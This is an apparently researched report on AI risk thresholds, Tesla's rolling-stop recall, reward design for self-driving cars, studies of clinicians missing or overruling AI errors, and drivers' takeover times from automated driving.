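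The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how heavily each error is being weighted. A clinic that recalls women at a probability of 5% is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has discussed the number.

The rule requires accurate probabilities, meaning that about two in a hundred of the women to whom the AI assigns 2% have cancer. Transpara's raw score is not a probability, so a hospital would need outcome data to convert it. The rule also assumes that the hospital has room for everyone above the threshold. The 97th-percentile cut-off in the spending case instead fixed the share of patients selected, regardless of how many were in need.

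### Who should choose the ratio?

There is no formula for deciding whether a miss is 20 or 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm may mean weeks of worry and a needless biopsy, while a miss may mean harsher treatment or an earlier death. The developer knows how many errors of each kind its software makes at each threshold, but suffers neither harm. The hospital knows how many follow-up appointments it can offer, but it also pays for them, which gives it a reason to prefer fewer recalls.

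A regulator can publicly set one ratio for everyone, but women differ in how they weigh the two harms. Since the patient bears both, there is a good case for asking her how she weighs them. A screening service could apply a different threshold to each woman without retraining anything, though staffing would be harder to plan and many women would want guidance on what to choose.

In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, and that the people affected need a way to shape the criteria. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options differ in kind and neither is better overall. On that view, more data will not end a disagreement between a woman who dreads a needless biopsy and one who dreads a late diagnosis.

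A public body could sensibly make the value judgement by setting a default ratio after hearing from patients and clinicians. Each hospital could then do the measurement, using its own data to turn the ratio into a threshold. The developer would have to publish the error rates needed to do this.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Car makers also have to weigh delay against risk. In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of cars testing its Full Self-Driving Beta, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The update let a car roll at up to 5.6 miles per hour through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop.

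Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions under which the car could go through a junction without making a full stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings, every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car needed a clear enough view. It also had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

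The software did what its engineers intended, and the recall concerned their decision. Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars, all of which had the defect, according to Tesla. The company knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. But a limited test with no known crashes cannot rule out a small increase in risk.

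The conditions amounted to a small operating domain, but the car's own system determined whether it was inside that domain. "No pedestrians detected" can mean that a junction is empty or that the car failed to detect someone there. A limit that relies on the system's own perception gives the least protection when that perception fails.

The same issue came up again in 2023, when Tesla recalled 362,758 cars for several faults that, according to Fortune (2023), included not coming to a complete stop. After Tesla revived its Mad Max driving mode in October 2025, people reported cars rolling through stop signs and speeding, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. These reports do not establish whether Tesla intended the behaviour, as it had in 2020, or whether the software made mistakes.

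### Writing a reward for good driving

Tesla's report describes the rolling stop as a list of explicit conditions. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each step. Training steers the program towards behaviour with a high total reward, so the developers must score safety, progress, comfort and obedience to the law on a single scale.

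Plausible reward formulas can easily go wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider a reward proportional to the distance covered along the route. A taxi that always stops halfway would score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second. Building the law into a reward is harder still. If developers count only the likely fine, rolling through an empty junction costs almost nothing.

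Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and were able to test nine of the reward functions in them by comparing a car that stays parked with one that sets off and crashes halfway. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score.

They also worked out how much risk each function would accept, using the same logic as the mammogram threshold. Set the score for staying parked at 0, the score for a completed trip at B and the score for a crash at −C. If the probability of a crash is q, driving scores better on average when (1 − q) × B > q × C, which means

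q < B / (B + C)

Here B is the harm from staying at home needlessly, like a false alarm, and C is the harm from setting off and crashing, like a miss. None of the nine functions required safer driving than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would manage. Even the strictest would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the team's rough estimate for such drivers. These were research projects, one set in a racing video game, so the result does not show what companies put on the road. It does show that experts can badly misjudge a trade-off when they don't work out what their numbers imply.

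One argument for small crash penalties is that a program facing a large one early in its training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the situations in which the team tested it.

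Many teams also reward habits that usually go with good driving. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise rewarding outcomes instead, and suggest putting a price on each one. The US Department of Transportation, for example, put the value of a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. People would still argue about the prices, but they could at least see the trade-off and criticise it.

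Later reviews found many of the same problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe functions that penalise a slow bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and others that ignore comfort altogether. They found no industry standard that defines safety in a form developers could use as a reward. They recommend penalties based on how severe a collision is and whom it involves, plus a smaller penalty whenever the car comes within a few seconds of hitting something.

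Adding more terms to the reward can create conflicts between them and make it harder to tune, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Developers can instead infer the reward from expert drivers' behaviour, but according to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), this takes a great deal of high-quality data and gives a result that is hard to explain.

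*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) proposes ranking the objectives instead of adding them up, so that a car never trades safety for comfort or speed. But a strictly applied ranking would keep the car parked, because setting off always adds some risk. Somebody still has to decide which risks are small enough for the car to ignore.

### Who can refuse to let it run?

Before a hospital uses an AI mammogram reader, it needs to know whether the product's approval covers its patients and X-ray machines. It can also run the software on its own cases without using the results in patient care, as the London team did with Google's AI, to check whether the software recalls too many women. The hospital can then exclude some groups, such as women with implants, or refuse the product. A national programme can overrule a hospital that wants to go ahead, as Britain's two-reader rule shows.

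In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Tesla did so for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with a few of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the certification that same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA is asking, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some of the standards did not apply. An inquiry like this can lead to changes, but it did not delay the launch.

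States can require companies to get permission in advance. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge for driverless rides. Local officials have less say. San Francisco officials objected to an expansion of robotaxi services in 2023, but the commission approved it anyway.

The evidence for such decisions is often crude. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how many miles they cover per disengagement, which is when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were. A cautious safety driver who takes over early also lowers the figure, even while preventing collisions. Having a safety driver aboard doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2018, a test car with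 a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

After release, restricting where and when a system may run can be the quickest remedy. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The only evidence so far is the complaint and three videos, and NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, Tesla could keep the cars off those streets during school hours while its engineers work on a proper fix.

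### The price of deciding in advance

Agreement takes time because many groups have a stake. For a robotaxi, they include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and taxi companies, whose priorities differ by region. *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) argues that the choices belong partly to transport planners and utilities commissions, since a fleet changes how a whole city's roads work. The paper points out that nobody spoke of jaywalkers until cars had changed the streets. If driverless cars create similar conflicts, people cannot settle all of them before launch, which is a reason to approve limited areas first and revisit the terms later.

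Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients. The extra AI check in Aberdeen found about one cancer per thousand women. If that rate held elsewhere, a service that screens 50,000 women a year and spends a year agreeing on the rules would miss the chance to diagnose about 50 cancers earlier.

A hasty decision, on the other hand, causes the same mistake in every case it covers. Tesla's update introduced rolling stops at stop signs across a whole test fleet, whereas a driver with that habit endangers only the people near one car. NHTSA's later investigation of Tesla's driving software, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), found that several incidents had happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland. Uniformity also makes repairs easier, since one update could switch off the rolling stop in every car that installed it. However, the feature had been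 in use for 15 months by then.

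## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes when they review its outputs?

The doctor who reviews an AI's output is often the last person who can stop a mistake from reaching a patient. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, declared that physicians are "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). That policy protects patients only if doctors can tell when the system is wrong.

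A doctor reviewing an AI's outputs can accept a wrong one, for example by sending a woman home because the AI missed her cancer, or reject a correct one, which is a false override. A study that counts only one of these errors can be misleading. For example, a reviewer who rejected half of all outputs at random would catch half of the system's mistakes but would also reject half of its correct outputs.

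### Why reviewers follow a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A doctor may act on a false alarm or stop looking because no alarm came. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

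In a related effect called anchoring, the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. A doctor who reads "abnormal" before listening to a heart may listen for a murmur and think she hears one. A colleague's opinion can also cause anchoring, whereas automation bias occurs only when the advice comes from a machine.

Researchers can't measure the effect of wrong AI advice just by counting the wrong answers that follow it, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) instead tests whether doctors are more likely to submit the AI's particular wrong diagnosis when they can see it.

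Following the machine is often sensible. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, an AI is right about 96%, and their mistakes are independent. The answer is always "normal" or "abnormal", so when the two disagree, exactly one of them is right:

- AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192
- AI wrong, doctor right: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

The AI is right in six out of seven disagreements, so a doctor who always gives way will do better than one who never does. If a fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, only the AI is right in 12% of cases and only the doctor is right in 32%. The doctor is then right in almost three-quarters of disagreements, so always giving way leads to more errors than never giving way.

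The doctor may have trouble noticing the change. If she never learns the true answers, her only clue is that she disagrees with the AI more often, in 44% of cases instead of 22%. Over ten recordings, that is about four disagreements instead of two, and she would disagree four or more times in about one set of ten out of six even if the AI were working properly.

Reviewers also pay less attention when mistakes are rare, because they may check hundreds of outputs without finding anything wrong. When the AI's flags are rarely right, reviewers can instead get used to dismissing them. In Aberdeen, only about one in 120 of the extra mammogram reviews found a cancer. Dismissing the AI that often could make a reader more likely to dismiss a flag that does point to a cancer.

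### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system malfunctioning. They recruited 48 participants in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendation.

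The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it. They then lowered its accuracy in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants overrode 58% of them and accepted the other 42%, even though the AI had made ten mistakes in the previous 30 recordings.

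The participants caught some of the AI's errors, and in each of the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI. But half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly during the experiment. In the last three blocks, the final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones, so the participants would have done better without the AI. In the first block, however, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they overrode some correct recommendations and would have scored higher by accepting every one.

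After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 participants (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and participants' average confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04.

Participants who answered first lost confidence in their own unaided answers before they lost trust in the AI, although those answers had not become worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. The advertised 96% may have encouraged this, because anyone who believed it had good reason to blame themselves for most disagreements.

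The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers point out. Participants saw no patient and had no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also unusual for a medical AI. A smaller or intermittent fault would probably be harder to notice, especially for a tired, busy doctor.

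Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to spot this kind of failure, because they can monitor results across many patients. For example, the London team testing Google's mammography AI noticed its excess recalls by counting them, without judging any images.

### Wrong advice in fluent prose

A heart-sound AI gives a one-word answer, but a large language model can write several paragraphs of plausible medical advice, with reasons, in which a reader has to find the mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in the journal NEJM AI in April 2026, reports on a randomised trial of such advice.

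The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and critically evaluating the models' answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

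Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups had sound advice, so the flawed advice probably had a larger effect in the other three cases. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The rest could not have been misled by it, so the averages also understate the effect on those who consulted it.

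The trial compares good advice with flawed advice but has no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that found a far lower catch rate. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters read medical information from GPT-4o that contained hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Senior doctors might do better, but junior doctors handle much of the paperwork in a hospital.

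A trial in a children's emergency department, published in October 2026, shows how much doctors' chance of catching an AI error depends on the kind of error (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge document that either staff assembled from a standard template or a language model drafted and a doctor checked. Of the 117 documents they could analyse, 58 had started as AI drafts.

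The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the records, but caught only six of the 22 medical abbreviations that it had written out wrongly. An invented symptom probably stands out to a doctor who has just examined the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like normal medical language, so the doctor has to check the original notes to see the mistake.

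None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that the assessors considered seriously harmful. That is reassuring for this department, but we can learn little about rare, serious errors from so few records. The result also means a hospital can't judge its reviewers by how much they edit. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to compare the finished documents with the original notes.

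Some of the models in these studies are already old, and newer ones make different mistakes. This matters less for the trials with planted errors, because the researchers, not the model, decided how often the advice was wrong. Sánchez is more concerned that the findings of harm come from single studies or from designs with clear weaknesses, and he concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the effect is. His own review has a weakness too, because he alone selected the studies and did not aim to include them all.

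### When the patients contradict the label

Doctors usually find out eventually how a patient fared, so in principle they can learn from experience that a system is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians recruited online.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

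The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between 70% and 20%, but they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. With those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients who had the same label. But a typical physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

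In a second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone. The physicians still generally trusted the classification and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was made a significant difference to how they prescribed. The bias may not be specific to AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without telling them that the labels came from an AI. The task was artificial, since the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label. In practice, doctors have more information, but they rarely see 60 similar patients in a row and learn each result within seconds.

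### Overruling a correct diagnosis

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Severe cases can be fatal without treatment, and cardiologists diagnose them mainly from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five American cardiologists to each read the same 200 scans twice, once with an AI's assessment and once without, with at least four weeks between the two rounds. An expert panel had already judged that 100 of the patients had severe stenosis.

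The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists missed severe disease in 103 of 500 readings (20.6%) without its help and in 81 (16.2%) with it, an improvement that was not statistically significant. In each of those 81 readings, the cardiologist did not accept the AI's correct answer.

Most of the errors involved low-gradient stenosis. A narrow valve normally causes a large pressure difference across it, and cardiologists rely heavily on that sign. In low-gradient cases the difference stays modest, for example because a weak heart is pumping less blood. Working alone, the cardiologists missed 34% of low-gradient cases and 6% of the more obvious ones. With the AI, they missed 28% and about 3%. Low-gradient cases accounted for roughly 75 of the 81 remaining errors. The AI's advice was therefore most useful when its flag contradicted the sign that cardiologists usually trust.

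Playford and colleagues blame a lack of trust and well-established habits. One cardiologist's accuracy did not improve with the AI, and when they excluded this person, the improvement for the other four became statistically significant. That result is weak evidence because they chose whom to exclude after seeing the data.

The cardiologists also had some reason for caution. The AI flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, so about 15% of its flags were for patients whom the panel had not classed as severe. The researchers argue that these patients had signs of heart damage and might benefit from a closer look. The AI's perfect record on severe cases is also less impressive than it sounds, because the AI uses the scan's measurements and clinical guidelines, and the study defined severe disease using similar measurements. The research team developed the software, and one member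 works for the company Echo IQ.

Editing can also make a good draft slightly worse. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 patients, and assessors rated the notes' completeness from 1 to 5. Notes the physicians wrote themselves scored 4.03, the AI's unedited drafts 4.34, and drafts the physicians had edited 4.23. The physicians evidently removed some content the assessors valued, but the difference is small, and a doctor may have good reasons to shorten a note.

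Doctors sometimes accept wrong outputs and sometimes reject right ones, which makes their errors harder to fix. A warning that makes doctors more sceptical may help with flawed diagnoses from ChatGPT, but it would have made the cardiologists perform worse. A useful remedy has to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### Do explanations help?

A popular proposal is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that a doctor can check it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three got advice from GPT-4 in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification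 for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, or the same as its first choice when it gave a list. In the "right" column, the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both correct. In the "wrong" column, both were incorrect.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
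|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% | 80.0% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the AI explained its reasoning step by step. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this reasoning helped them judge whether the AI was right. But the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often with the reasoning as without it, so it did not help them catch mistakes. Part of the gain came from the AI being more accurate, as it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. The radiologists also accepted more of the correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% without.

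The researchers tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the AI was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this restriction excluded the cases where the format had made the most difference.

The radiologists followed wrong first choices far more often when the system gave a list of five diagnoses, even though listing alternatives is supposed to keep a doctor's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can look like a complete set, so the reader stops considering diagnoses that are not listed.

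Explanations may be riskier for beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none. Students who don't yet know a subject have little to check an explanation against, and tend to learn the mistake along with the reasons given for it.

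### Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's

Schlicker and colleagues had half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, expecting this to reduce anchoring. It made no difference to accuracy over the whole experiment. Participants who had answered first still abandoned their answers after seeing the AI's, and in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation straight away.

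Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors use a custom version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own answers. The AI produced its own diagnoses and then wrote a comparison of its views with the doctor's. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references only, 82% when they answered first and then revised their answers with the AI, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap below ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, which matter most in practice, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

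This trial included no planted errors, so it mainly measures how well doctors use good advice. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it but fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that anchoring can affect the AI. When doctors went first, they pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. Across the 58 cases examined, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor may mistake this repetition for confirmation. The obvious fix is to give the AI only the case at first and show it the doctor's answers later.

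So there is no good evidence that answering first protects doctors from an AI's mistakes, but it may help them keep their own skills. It also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Without that record, neither team could have shown that the advice was turning right answers into wrong ones. A hospital can also keep the two opinions independent and send every disagreement to another person. Aberdeen did this when only the AI suggested a recall, and the first reader there could not quietly switch to the AI's answer.

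### Training and traffic lights

The evidence on training is limited. All 44 physicians in the NEJM AI trial had taken a 20-hour AI course, so the trial had no untrained group that could support Ashoo's claim that training made no difference to automation bias. The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead trained doctors, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. Training did not stop doctors from rejecting good advice either. The cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study learned about the AI before they used it and still overruled many of its correct diagnoses.

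There is better evidence for displays that show how uncertain an answer is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. As in the earlier trial, each physician assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. This trial used ChatGPT 5.1.

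Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations, and a rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

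Unlike a general warning, the light shows a doctor which answers to distrust, and it can also reassure her about a correct one. But Qazi and colleagues tested both pieces of information together, so their result does not show how much the light contributed. Other models may also detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong answer, and the doctor will have even more reason to accept it.

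The first component carries a risk, because a test score is useful only while the system performs as it did in the test. Participants in the heart-sound study also learned the AI's test accuracy in advance, and this may have led them to keep relying on the system after it had stopped working.

### The time a review takes

The cardiologists took an average of 5.97 minutes per scan alone and 4.53 minutes with the AI's assessment, a saving of 24%, or almost five hours over 200 scans. They saved nearly the same proportion on the low-gradient cases, where they most often went wrong, as on the easier ones (24.8% and 24.5%), so on average they did not spend the saved time on the harder scans.

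Reviews take longer when doctors give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when they saw the AI's answer first and 688 seconds when they answered first. The difference was not significant, but it became so after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, which raised the second figure to 723 seconds. The extra minute and a half per case would add half an hour over 20 patients.

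Checking a language model's answer properly can take far longer than reading it. Ashoo divides the work into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the information attributed to them, then judge whether the answer interprets them correctly, and then decide whether its conclusion follows and suits this patient. The first step takes a few clicks. For the last, the doctor may have to read the studies and work out the answer herself, in which case the AI has saved her very little time.

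## Can a driver take back control in time?

A cardiologist can spend several minutes checking an AI's reading of a heart scan, but a driver who has to take over from an automated driving system may have only a few seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 150 metres in five seconds.

### From the warning to a steady car

A takeover begins with a warning from the car or an event on the road, such as a lorry stopped ahead. The driver has to notice it, look up from whatever she was doing and work out what is happening around her. She then decides whether to brake or steer, gets her hands and feet back to the controls and acts. Finally, she has to steady the car in its lane at a safe speed.

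Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so their figures leave out the time needed to regain steady control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and individual drivers vary more than that. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants could have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions occur in these outlying cases.

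Two of the experiments show how much drivers' response times depend on the task. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds between drivers. Drivers who got a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. The drivers with the countdown didn't need to hurry, so their times mostly reflect when people choose to take over rather than how fast they can.

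Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes a delay. The last column converts each difference into the distance a car travels at 30 metres a second.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | +15 m |
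| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Getting a warning instead of none | −0.58 s | −17 m |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −30 m |
| Hearing the warning instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible warnings each come from five studies or fewer.

An extra second or so of delay can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second sounds a warning 150 metres before a stopped lorry. If the driver brakes after 2.72 seconds, the car has already travelled 82 metres. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres, so the car stops about 4 metres short of the lorry. If she was holding a phone and takes 1.33 seconds longer to brake, she has less than 29 metres left and hits the lorry at about 80 kilometres an hour.

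*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may not be the cause, because a more dangerous situation could produce both the faster takeovers and the crashes. The two reviews also report opposite results on urgency, possibly because they define it differently. Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations, while in the smaller review takeover times were 36.7% longer after urgent requests.

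Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, and they probably expect a problem before the session ends. A commuter whose car has driven the same road without trouble for months has much less reason to expect one.

### Watching at level 2, waiting at level 3

A level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout, while a level 3 driver may look away until the car alerts them to take over. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over at level 2 and 2.80 seconds at level 3 or above, probably because the level 3 participants more often had something else to do and usually had more time to respond.

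The lower figure does not make level 2 safer, because a level 3 driver responds to an alarm, whereas a level 2 driver may first have to realise that the car hasn't detected a lorry ahead. If she assumes the car is about to brake, she can lose several seconds while looking straight at the lorry.

Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system of this kind must bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in ten seconds, and the system must keep driving safely over that distance.

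Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review in which ten seconds was considered adequate and another in which anything under seven was considered too short for a fully distracted driver. The limit will still be too short for some drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, so the rule also requires the car to stop by itself.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable system

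The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone sold a self-driving car. Her paper considers operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody must notice if the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for years is unlikely to be checking. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a car that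 checks only for a hand on the wheel doesn't detect whether the driver is watching the road.

Takeovers also demand skills that automation gives people little chance to practise. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, but after a long time only monitoring, she may overcorrect like a beginner. She usually has to take over because something is wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this. A driver looking up from her phone has to do the same in a second or two.

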